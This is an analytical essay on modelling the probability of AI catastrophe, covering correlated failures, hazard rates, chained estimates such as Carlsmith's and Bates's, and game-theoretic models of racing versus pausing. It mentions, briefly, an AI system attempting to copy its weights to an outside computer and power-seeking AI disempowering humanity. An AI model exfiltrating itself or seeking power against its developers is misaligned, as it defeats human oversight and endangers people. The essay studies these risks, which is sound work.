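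For a developer deciding whether to publish, the correlation between failures can matter more than the size of q. Suppose AI is certain to arrive, and publication (of model weights, for instance) would raise the number of builders from one to three. If the cause of failure is shared, publication leaves the risk unchanged, whether q is 1% or 50%. If the causes are independent and q is small, publication roughly triples the risk. Two people who agree that q is 10% could therefore disagree about whether publication is harmful, because they disagree about whether failures are correlated. The size of q still matters to anyone weighing the added risk against the benefits of openness.

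Publication can also change the correlation. Developers who copy a published design will tend to share its faults, so three copies may add less risk than three original designs. This helps if the design is good, but if it is worse than what the developers would have built on their own, they all take on the same higher risk.

Independence between safeguards instead makes a catastrophe less likely, if the catastrophe requires all of them to fail. Two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time both fail 1% of the time if they are independent, and 10% if they always fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses correlated failure in alignment techniques, which may share failure modes. If all developers rely on the same few techniques, the developers' failures are more correlated, but each developer's q may be higher.

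The argument for treating the arrival of AI as one draw is strongest if the first safe system prevents later disasters. If several companies finish within months of each other, the first safe system may not have time to prevent a disaster caused by another. The independent formula can also exaggerate the danger, because people react to what they see. *Safety Cases* (2024) rejects the formula as a model of many AI systems in use together. If developers catch one system trying to copy its weights to an outside computer, they will probably watch similar systems more closely or switch them off. This helps only if the first serious attempt fails, because people can't respond to an attempt that causes human extinction.

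Even a single developer may face more than one kind of catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that misuse of AI and a gradual accumulation of harm could each be catastrophic without a takeover by misaligned AI, so solving alignment would not remove the whole risk. If takeover and catastrophic misuse are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 19%. The risks may also be negatively correlated, because discovering that AI cannot realistically seize power could make misuse more likely. A constant q can cover all these dangers, but one that covers only takeover will make a developer with good alignment methods look safer than it is.

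### Risk that ends and risk that continues

In the fixed-probability model, whoever survives the first launch is safe from AI afterwards. If the danger continues while people use the technology, q has no definite value without a time limit. A hazard rate of 1% a year gives a probability of 10% over ten years and 63% over a century, so two forecasters using different time limits could quote very different figures for the same yearly danger.

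The distinction also affects the value of faster technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, first assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. For example, a world with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses but poor defences runs the same risk every year it stays in that condition. If technology advances twice as fast, the world spends half as long at each dangerous level and runs half the risk there. If technology stops advancing at a level that carries any risk, a catastrophe is certain eventually. Faster progress therefore reduces the total risk unless technology never becomes safe, in which case a catastrophe is certain at either speed.

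They then consider risk that comes from the development of new technology, the category to which the launch of advanced AI belongs. In a simplified version, the hazard rate is proportional to v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress and ζ (the Greek letter zeta) measures how sharply danger rises with speed. Faster progress also shortens the time it takes to cover a given stretch of technology, so the accumulated hazard over that stretch is proportional to

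v^(ζ − 1).

The fixed-probability model assumes that ζ is 1, so each new technology carries the same risk whenever it arrives, and speed makes no difference. If ζ is greater than 1, moving faster increases the accumulated hazard, perhaps because people have less time to learn from one experiment before they start the next. When ζ is 2, for example, doubling the speed doubles the hazard. If ζ is less than 1, moving faster reduces the hazard, and doubling the speed cuts it by about 29% when ζ is ½.

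Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that people spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Growth can therefore raise risk at first and lower it later. In one simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-run survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. They conclude in the December 2025 version that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

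This result is about the speed of technology in general, and the 2024 paper warns that it may not hold if only some technologies speed up. Advancing AI without advancing the defences against it could raise the total risk. The main results with a policy response also assume that governments balance consumption and safety well, which is doubtful in a race between AI companies. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, takes the paper to show that pausing merely prolongs exposure to danger. But according to a passage it quotes, faster growth increases the risk from new technology if danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation.

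AI development probably involves both types of risk. In Gan's model, an existing system poses a danger for as long as it runs, and each advance to a stronger one adds more. Suppose the advances contribute an accumulated hazard of 0.10 and the systems already in use add 0.005 a month. Over 18 months the total is 0.19, which gives a 17% chance of catastrophe. If the developer takes 36 months to make the same advances and does no extra safety work, the total is 0.28 and the chance is 24%. A slowdown is therefore worthwhile only if it produces enough safety knowledge to make up for the longer exposure.

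### A known risk and an uncertain one

A q of 10% can describe two different situations. In one, every launch has a 10% chance of catastrophe and nobody can learn anything beforehand that would change the odds. In the other, there is a 10% chance that catastrophe is certain and a 90% chance that there is no danger. As with Lohn's two experts, the difference matters only to a developer that can wait for evidence.

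With the earlier payoffs of 100 for safe AI, 60 for no AI and 0 for a catastrophe, launching gives 90 on average in either case. In the uncertain case, a perfect test before launch would reveal the danger one time in ten, and the developer would hold back and get 60. Otherwise it would launch and get 100, for an average of 96. Even a test that catches only half of the dangerous cases, without false alarms, would raise the average to 93. If the 10% is known and irreducible, the developer learns nothing from any test, and the average stays at 90.

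Bostrom's model with safety tests starts from even greater uncertainty. The true risk could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, so the average is 50%. A test fails with a probability equal to the true risk. Without any safety work in the meantime, one pass lowers the average to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%. These tests separate terrible systems from tolerable ones fairly well but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Bostrom adds that their value depends on whether the people in charge are willing to change their plans when a test fails.

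Uncertainty about q is closely related to how correlated the developers' risks are. If the danger lies in a shared fact, such as whether a common training method works, one developer's test results are evidence about everyone's AI, and sharing them could prevent a disaster elsewhere. If each developer instead runs an independent and irreducible risk, a rival's results are of no use to it. With independent risks of 10%, the tenth launch is as dangerous as the first even after nine safe ones, whereas a single safe launch would prove that a shared all-or-nothing danger is absent. A single q therefore can't show how much developers would gain by sharing their test results.

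### Estimates built from a chain of steps

One way to estimate the risk is to break a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) does this for AI that can plan and understands its own strategic position. By 2070, building such systems must become possible and affordable, and there must be strong incentives to do so. Safe versions must be much harder to build than versions that look useful but seek power against their makers' wishes. Some of these dangerous systems must gain enough influence to do great harm and go on to disempower nearly all of humanity, and this must amount to an existential catastrophe.

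Carlsmith originally estimated about 5%, which he later raised to around 10%. Low and high estimates for the steps give a range of about 1% to 40% for the original figure. These totals are unconditional because they include the chance that people can build the AI and want to, so the q they imply is higher.

Long chains can make an event look less likely than it is. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and lowering a few of those estimates out of caution soon makes the result small. But an event that requires many steps isn't necessarily improbable, as *AI doom is not only disjunctive* points out. Ten steps at 99% each still give 90%. People with similar confidence about each step can also get very different answers depending on whether they list the requirements for disaster or for survival. Nate Soares starts from the things that must all go right for alignment to succeed. If there are four of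 them, each with an 80% chance, the probability of success is only 41%.

The probabilities of different steps may also depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose that, depending on this fact, two steps are either both 90% likely or both 10% likely, and each has an average probability of 50%. The average chance that both happen is 41%, but multiplying the two averages gives 25%. Carlsmith acknowledges that his tests with randomly drawn probabilities miss some correlations of this kind.

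*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive program, built with the modelling software Analytica. Users enter their own probabilities and can compare them with those of researchers who reviewed his report. The reviewers' median answer is 9.15%. A curve fitted to their answers implies that about 10% of experts would answer above 17% and about 5% above 27%. Some reviewers have no total because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's breakdown. Users can also give weight to broader arguments, such as the worry that humans would lose their position to a more capable species.

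The program's creators accept that an expected-value calculation merging such different opinions into one probability would be hard to defend. Showing the spread of opinion is more honest, but it still doesn't measure the danger. Experts with similar training could all make the same mistake, and then their agreement would mean little.

Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* starts from a similar chain and reaches a much lower figure. Bates surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom called themselves experts to some degree, and asked them about the risk given that somebody invents artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers for the steps gives 18.7%, and asking directly for the total risk gives 23.2%. For the experts alone, the figures are 29.6% and 39.1%. But when Bates accounts for the uncertainty in each step, the best estimate drops to 1.6%, and the true risk is more likely than not below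 3%.

The drop occurs because one very unlikely step makes the whole chain very unlikely. If people's estimates for each step range over orders of magnitude, many combinations will include at least one tiny probability. Most possible worlds then have a low risk, and a minority have a very high one. Bates recommends spending more on finding out which kind of world we live in, for example by studying how likely alignment is to be easy.

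The 1.6% figure is much weaker, because it relies on a geometric mean. This average multiplies numbers together and takes a root, so very small values pull it down sharply. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 25.5%, but the geometric mean is only about 7%. A critic of the forum version of Bates's essay notes that the geometric mean is zero even if there is a 99% chance that doom is certain and a 1% chance that there is no risk. For a decision about a single launch, the ordinary average is the right one, and uncertainty about independent steps does not lower it. Bates's survey is therefore compatible with a q near 19% even if the true risk is probably under 3%.

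Bates also lists faults in the survey, including questions that respondents understood in different ways. The calculation covers only AI that escapes human control, and Bates says the result depends on the model's structure.

### Why start with a constant

A constant q is almost certainly wrong in detail, but assuming one helps show where researchers disagree. Suppose two researchers put q at 10% and think advanced AI is inevitable, but only one thinks publishing a new training method is dangerous. With a constant q, publication couldn't change the risk, so the worried researcher must believe something that the model leaves out. Perhaps the method would help a careless company win, deprive the field of two years of safety work or lead to more independent attempts. Evidence could bear on each of these claims. For instance, researchers can check whether models from different companies fail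 the same safety tests.

The creators of the Analytica program describe how a shared model helped resolve a dispute over decommissioning the oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had been in a stalemate for years. The model focused their discussion on specific assumptions, and 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan. A model of AI risk is less likely to produce agreement, because nobody can yet examine a superintelligence the way those groups could study real platforms. It can still show which assumption two people are arguing about.

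A more detailed model would need a risk for each developer, a rate of safety progress and a correlation between failures. Nobody has good measurements of any of these, so the extra detail can make a guess look more precise than it is. The detail is worth adding when a decision would change one of these quantities. Publication, for example, would do so if it brought in new developers or gave safety researchers less time.

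## Race or pause when both sides face the same risk

Companies and governments often defend fast AI development by saying that if the United States stops, China will build superintelligence first. Chinese officials can say the same about the United States. This argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building, no matter what the other does. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on q, even if q is the same for both sides and neither can lower it.

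*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), by Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, sets out the game in reply to two writers who think an agreement to stop is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that any treaty would be unstable because either side could break out and reach superintelligence first. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence works for nuclear weapons because a country can own them without using them, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. On Ash's argument, a country that has stopped has nothing to retaliate with once its rival switches on a safe superintelligence. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

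### The payoffs

Two sides each choose whether to build superintelligence or pause. Let W be the payoff from winning with a safe AI, L the payoff from losing to a rival whose AI is safe, and D the payoff from a catastrophe. The payoff is 0 if neither side builds, so W is positive and D is negative. L is usually negative too, because the winner can use its AI to dominate the loser. If both sides build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe.

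| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | (1 − q)L + qD |
| Build | (1 − q)W + qD | (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD |

If the rival builds, building is better than pausing by (1 − q)(W − L)/2, which is positive whenever winning is better than losing and q is below 1. The term qD cancels because the rival's building creates the same risk whether or not the other side builds. A side that is certain its rival will build should therefore build too, however large the catastrophe. The same cancellation drives the race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

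If the rival pauses, the risk no longer cancels, because nobody will run it unless this side builds. Building alone is better than a mutual pause only if

q < W / (W + |D|),

where |D| is the size of the loss in a catastrophe. Suppose, as Papenhausen does, that losing is as bad as winning is good, so L = −W. Below the threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if the other does.

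The threshold is the break-even risk in the one-developer model when the world without AI is valued at 0. If q is fixed, the race is a stag hunt exactly when the risk is high enough that a developer with no rivals would choose not to build.

Ash's 50% threshold is right if doom is as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Papenhausen finds 99 plausible and calls 9 conservative, since doom means a complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction.

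Setting W at 1, L at −1 and D at −9 shows how the order of the outcomes changes.

| This side | Rival | Payoff at q = 5% | Payoff at q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Builds | Pauses | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Builds | Builds | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Pauses | Builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, a side gains 0.50 by building while its rival pauses, so an unenforced promise to pause gives the rival little assurance. If the risk is 20%, the side would lose 1.00 by breaking that promise.

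The threshold compares a mutual pause with building alone. L doesn't appear in it because a side doesn't lose to its rival in either outcome. L matters only if the rival builds, and then building is already the better reply. A greater fear of losing strengthens that preference but cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. For the same reason, the threshold doesn't depend on each side's chance of winning if both build.

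Papenhausen also disputes Ash's contrast with nuclear weapons. Building them may be a prisoner's dilemma, but using them is closer to a stag hunt if each side can retaliate and a first strike would weaken the retaliation. In the post's example, both sides get 0 if neither strikes. A side that strikes alone gets −2, two sides that strike each other get −4, and a side that is struck without striking gets −5. Each side therefore does best by doing what it expects the other to do. With AI, the danger of losing control of one's own system acts as the deterrent, as the enemy's missiles do in the nuclear case.

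Even above the threshold, a mutual race is an equilibrium, so each side will pause only if it is sure enough that the other will too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a game between two firms that can change speed at any time, and find a similar overlap in which both racing and pacing are equilibria at intermediate levels of risk.

### How sure each side must be

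The post doesn't work out how much assurance a side needs, but the answer follows from its payoffs. Let p be one side's confidence that the other will pause, and keep L at −W. If the rival does pause, pausing is better than building by q|D| − (1 − q)W. If the rival builds, pausing is worse by (1 − q)W. Weighting these two amounts by p and 1 − p shows that pausing is the better choice if

p > (1 − q)W / (q|D|).

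If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side facing a q of 11%, just above the threshold, should pause only when it is about 90% confident that its rival will. The required confidence falls to about 44% at a q of 20% and 11% at a q of 50%.

The formula can be used to estimate roughly how much verification is worth. Suppose American officials think there is a 30% chance that China would keep to a pause, and inspections would raise this to 60%. If q is 20%, the inspections change the officials' best choice from building to pausing. If q is 11%, building is still the best choice even with inspections, and if q is 50%, pausing is best even without them. China also needs enough confidence that the United States would keep to a pause, and each side has to believe that the other is confident enough.

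Each side gains q|D| if both pause instead of racing. If q is 20%, this gain is 1.8 times the prize for winning, so both could afford to spend a great deal on inspectors. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an agreement between the United States and China can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

Although L has no effect on the threshold, it does affect the confidence a side needs. For any L, pausing in a stag hunt is better if

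p > (1 − q)(W − L)/2 ÷ [q|D| − (1 − q)(W + L)/2].

When q is 20%, the required confidence rises from 44% to 62% if losing is three times as bad as winning is good, and to 80% if losing is as bad as doom. Aschenbrenner's and Ash's fear of falling behind is therefore a good reason to demand strict verification.

### Unequal stakes and unequal odds

Losing might be less bad than winning is good. One commenter on the post argues that a rival is unlikely to wipe out the losers, and that most of a side's values will survive if the winner shares them. Suppose losing to a safe rival is no worse than a world without superintelligence, so L is 0. If doom is still nine times as bad as winning is good, both sides prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause when q is below about 5%, which game theorists call a deadlock. Between 5% and 10% the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10% it is a stag hunt, as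 before.

A favourite in the race also has less reason to want a pause. With L back at −W, a side that would win four races out of five prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause if q is below about 6%, although its weaker rival does not. At a q of 20% both prefer a mutual pause, but the favourite needs to be 56% sure that the other side will pause before it will pause itself, while the weaker side needs to be only 24% sure. The favourite loses more by pausing while its rival builds, because it gives up a race it would probably have won. An agreement that offers both sides the same assurance may therefore satisfy the weaker side but not the favourite.

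### What leaders want from superintelligence

The ratio of nine depends on a judgment about what leaders value. The same commenter points out that someone who wants to use the resources of the whole reachable universe for their own values could gain more from winning than they would lose from doom. The commenter doubts that real decision-makers reason this way, but thinks they may care about their own survival, since building superintelligence quickly could let an ageing leader live almost for ever instead of dying of old age.

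Papenhausen replies that most people in government aren't thinking about life extension, though company leaders might be. The commenter expects those in government to start around the time they take existential risk seriously, since both ideas follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

On Bostrom's figures, the threshold is 97.1% for a leader who values only years of life. If the winner shares its medicine, the loser gains just as many years, so below that threshold the game is a deadlock, in which both sides prefer to race. Such leaders would then have no use for a treaty at almost any level of risk. Papenhausen's conclusion therefore depends on leaders seeing extinction as far worse than an ordinary human death.

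### When the two sides disagree about the risk

Both sides may consider doom equally bad and still disagree about how likely it is. Suppose American leaders put q at 20% and Chinese leaders put it at 5%, and both consider doom nine times as bad as winning is good. The Chinese leaders do better by building, whether or not the Americans build. If the Americans know this, they should build too, even though they expect a payoff of −1.80 from the race. The side with the lower estimate decides the result unless the other side can persuade it or change its payoffs with penalties or concessions.

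Uncertainty about a rival's estimate of q can also prevent a pause. If the Americans think there is only a 60% chance that Chinese leaders put q above the threshold, they can't be more than 60% sure that China will pause voluntarily. That is enough to justify an American pause if q is 20%, but not if it is 11%.

Papenhausen argues that most of the relevant decision-makers in the West already fear doom enough for an agreement to be feasible. Amodei and Musk have both given estimates of 10% or more. Altman has said only that the risk isn't zero, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". These statements are fairly weak support, because 10% is exactly the threshold at a ratio of nine, and Altman and Hassabis could both mean a number well below that. On the Chinese side, Papenhausen mentions a speech in which Xi Jinping referred to loss-of-control risks, but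 admits that an outsider can't easily interpret it.

### When the loser's AI is dangerous too

In the basic game, the first superintelligence determines the outcome. If it is safe, it stops or controls any that come later. But the side that loses the race might still finish its own system, and that system might escape control. Papenhausen notes in the comments that, in that case, pausing can be the better choice even if the rival builds a superintelligence.

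Let k be the chance that a misaligned AI built by the loser causes a catastrophe despite the winner's safe one. If the two sides' failures are independent, a second builder adds (1 − q)qk to the total risk. Joining the race also gains that builder (1 − q)W, the value of an even chance of winning, again with L at −W. The extra danger outweighs the gain if

q > W / (k|D|).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and k is 1, a side should pause whatever its rival does once q is above about 11%. Mutual pausing is then the only equilibrium, and neither side needs to trust the other. Game theorists call this a harmony game. If k is one-half, the game is a stag hunt when q is between 10% and 22%, and a harmony game above that. If k is one-tenth, no value of q is high enough to produce a harmony game.

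The result also assumes that the two AIs' failures would be independent. If both would fail for the same reason, a second attempt adds no danger, and the game above the threshold is again a stag hunt. Someone who thinks alignment is solved either for everyone or for nobody therefore has more reason to worry about whether a rival will keep its promise to pause than someone who thinks each developer's risk is independent.

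### Doubts about the prize

The idea that the AI race is a stag hunt, or "trust dilemma", is older than Papenhausen's post. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that these assumptions, which might lead the United States to race, also make a race extremely dangerous, because it raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also denies that going fast is clearly in a racer's selfish interest.

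In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum make their case with four payoff tables. The table for the view they oppose is a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3 to each side, a mutual race 2 to each, and holding back alone 0. They first lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, which makes the dilemma worse but doesn't end it. They then lower racing alone to 3, because winning may bring less than supporters of racing hope. Finally, they raise mutual restraint to 5 for the benefits of cooperation and perhaps deterrence, which turns the game into a stag hunt.

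The first side to build very advanced AI might dominate a rival that still had today's systems, but not one that was only slightly behind. A rival could also steal the leader's model weights, or sabotage its data centres before the lead became decisive. Even an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, might not help the leader, because the speed would increase the chance that nobody controlled the result.

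The numbers in the tables are only meant to rank the outcomes, so they can't show how much verification either side needs. The paper also treats racing as a cause of danger, and it keeps the payoff for racing alone at 4 when it adds the catastrophic risks to the table. With a fixed q, a lone builder runs the same risk as two competing builders, and that ends the prisoner's dilemma if doom is bad enough.

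Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether to race a rival that will race regardless. They consider that case unrealistic because a country that races makes its rival more likely to race too. Papenhausen's game leaves out this influence, since each side takes the other's choice as given. Suppose q is 20% and the rival has a 30% chance of pausing whatever this side does. Building then gives −1.56 on average and pausing gives −1.82. If an open decision to pause would raise the rival's chance of pausing to 60%, pausing would give −1.04 on average and become the better choice.

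### When a cheat can be caught

In Papenhausen's game, a side that builds alone is sure to finish first. In practice, its rival might notice and start building too. Aarne and Petrie (2025) model this possibility in *Part III* of their report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. The guarantees would come from a processor attached to each AI chip, which could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used or block forbidden uses. Their model starts with an agreement in force and assumes that it collapses into an unrestricted race as soon as one side detects cheating by the other.

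Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side. Let V be the value of winning the race safely, and w the chance that the first side to cheat goes on to win. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither side gains by cheating if

V × (1 − q) × w < 1.

With V at 1.5 and q at 10%, the agreement is stable as long as w, a side's chance of winning if it cheats, is below 74%. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if the odds of winning are about three to one or better. Aarne and Petrie think chip-based verification could plausibly detect violations fast enough to keep the odds below that.

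These values make a catastrophe (−1) only twice as bad as a victory (+0.5) is good. At that ratio, the threshold in Papenhausen's game is 33%, so a 10% risk would give a prisoner's dilemma. Detection makes the agreement stable at a much lower risk, because a side caught cheating early faces a race it might lose. Verification therefore raises each side's confidence in the other and also lowers the payoff from cheating.

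If cheating guaranteed victory (w = 1), the agreement would be stable only if q were above 1 − 1/V, which is 33% when V is 1.5. The report gives this cutoff as 1/V, which doesn't follow from its own inequality. The agreement's stability is also sensitive to V. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperation (V = 2) and q is 10%, w has to stay below 56%, which leaves little time to detect a violation. Raising q to 33% would bring the limit back up to about 75%.

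The same condition applies to a country deciding whether to join. If V is 1.5 and q is 10%, a leading country with an 80% chance of winning outside the agreement can expect 1.08 from racing, slightly more than the 1 it gets from cooperating. It would join if q were above about 17%, or if the weaker country offered concessions that made cooperation about 8% more valuable.

Aarne and Petrie warn that if chips physically block forbidden work, a country that found a way around the block could gain a large lead while its rivals were still bound by the rules, which would raise w. Using chips that only report forbidden work tends to keep w closer to 50%, since every country still has unrestricted chips and can respond quickly. But if an agreement based on reporting broke down, all those chips would be available for a sudden and dangerous race.

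Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat by a rival as no better than extinction makes the agreement look more stable than it is. In their main example, the limit on w falls from 74% to 68% if losing to a safe rival is worth 0.3 instead of 0.

### A frontrunner and a laggard

A pause can also mean developing AI more slowly and carefully. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call the cautious option a moratorium, but a state that chooses it can still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. A state that races is more likely to win, but its victory carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. That figure is a judgment based on expert surveys in which between 38% and 51% of researchers gave very bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

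The state's choice depends mainly on C, the cost of a catastrophe measured in units of a safe win. It also depends on the gap in capability between the two states, how much better it is to win than to lose, and how uncertain the technology is. Roussel and colleagues describe four possible "worlds":

- Preemption: both states race, and this is the only stable outcome.
- Trust: both prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt.
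- Safe Harmony: both pause, because the catastrophe would be too costly.
- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races.

By their formulas, two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, at the lower level of uncertainty modelled, are in Preemption if C is below about 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony if it is higher. A state that races while its equal pauses wins 82% of the time. If it always won, the boundary between Preemption and Trust would rise to about 2.3, which is Papenhausen's threshold for a 15% risk in different units.

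Subversion requires a large gap between the two states. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. The frontrunner still wins 62% of the time, and it may prefer those odds to the added danger of racing. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the frontrunner therefore pauses and the laggard races. A unilateral pause can be rational for a leader in this model, whereas in Papenhausen's basic game a side that pauses alone always loses.

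Greater uncertainty and a smaller advantage for the winner both make a pause easier to sustain. For equal states, doubling the uncertainty lowers the boundary between Preemption and Trust from 1.6 to about 0.8, because racing becomes a less reliable way to win. Reducing the winner's advantage by 30% has almost the same effect.

Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and they cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are evidence that more people are worried, but not of how leaders would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival, which is what C measures. The model also assumes that both states know C and agree on it, and that the race ends when one of them succeeds. Roussel and colleagues say that competition still dominates.

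### The case for racing

None of these models proves that a country should pause on its own. If a rival will build superintelligence anyway, the useful comparison is between racing and letting the rival win. Someone who considers the rival careless or oppressive may reasonably prefer to race.

In one simulation from online debates about AI policy, which relies on explicit guesses, a race between the United States and China turns out slightly better on average than the United States staying out. Outcomes are scored from 0 for extinction to 1 for safe AI built by an international consortium. In a race, China starts about a year behind. An American victory carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and scores 0.95 if catastrophe is avoided. A Chinese victory carries a 20% risk and scores 0.8 if catastrophe is avoided. If the United States stays out, China takes more care, which lowers the risk to 15%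 and raises the score for success to 0.85. The average score is 0.754 with a race and 0.722 without one.

This q depends on the builder, but racing would still be preferable if every builder ran the same risk. On the simulation's figures, the United States wins the race about 53% of the time, so a safe outcome is worth about 0.88 on average after a race and 0.85 if China builds alone. A common q multiplies both values by 1 − q, so racing remains the better choice at any risk short of certainty. As in Papenhausen's table, once the rival is sure to build, the risk of catastrophe is the same either way and doesn't affect the choice.

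The advantage is fragile, because it would disappear if the race itself raised the risk posed by an American-built AI from 10% to about 16%. The simulation also compares racing with trying to persuade China to join the consortium, which carries a risk of only 2%. If persuasion has a 10% chance of success and China builds alone when it fails, the average is 0.748, just below racing. At 20% it is 0.774, above racing. The two options break even at about 12 or 13%, so even someone who accepts all the other guesses should prefer persuasion unless it is very likely to fail.

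A commenter objected to the assumption that China is certain to finish first if the United States doesn't race, since China might slow down too, or the United States might develop AI more carefully and still win. The simulation's creator accepted the point and said the risk figures were meant to represent a typical reader's views. The creator personally put the risk at about 60% with a race and 45% without one. If the other values stay the same and China builds alone when the United States stays out, these estimates reverse the result, giving about 0.35 for racing and 0.47 for staying out.

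*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, is more pessimistic about cooperation. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth. This starting point assumes that each country gains by defecting against a cooperative rival, which, with a fixed q, is true only if both countries think the risk is below the threshold.

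## Should developers know how advanced their rivals are?

The models of racing and pausing left out that real developers can make their own AI safer, for instance by testing a system for longer or by rejecting a faster but riskier method. These precautions take time, which a rival may use to get ahead. How much safety a developer gives up therefore depends on how far ahead or behind it thinks it is. Disclosing capabilities can change that belief, and so change q.

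Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded in *Racing to the precipice* (2013 report, journal version 2016) that it is dangerous for developers to know how advanced their rivals are. In their model, the world is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In a later model, where luck can decide the race, complete ignorance is still safest, but knowing a rival's capability often makes developers more careful.

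### Teams that choose their own safety

The 2013 model has n teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a capability x, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is x − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely, so the winner's choice of s now determines q.

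A team can add at most one point to its score by dropping all precautions, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, the most capable team usually wins however careful it is. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat a fully careful rival by taking no precautions.

A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1. Since e is measured against the disaster, two bitter rivals can have low enmity if they fear the disaster much more than defeat. In Papenhausen's main example, where a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, e is only 0.2.

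### Three states of knowledge

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The teams are then all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s. We can find s by considering a team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the gain is εes/µ.
- It would have won one race in n anyway, and in those races it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The cost is ε/n.

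No team wants to change its safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = µ / (en).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability but not the others'. A weak team seldom wins, so the danger of its own AI seldom matters to it, and it gives up a lot of safety for a better chance. A strong team will probably win anyway and has more to lose. In equilibrium a team with capability x chooses

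s = x / K, where K = en − e + 1,

up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, and the probability of disaster is

1 − nµ / ((n + 1)K) if µ is below K, and

Kⁿ / ((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ (delta) be the leader's advantage in capability. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must set its own safety at s − Δ or slightly lower. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The second team is indifferent when these are equal, so the most safety the leader can afford is

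s = Δ / e,

again up to 1. The leader can be fully careful if its advantage is at least e, but if the two are level it can't afford any safety at all. Averaging over all possible gaps gives a probability of disaster of

1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) if µ is below e, and

1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise.

The table applies these formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (µ) | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Both known |
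|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0% | 72% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |

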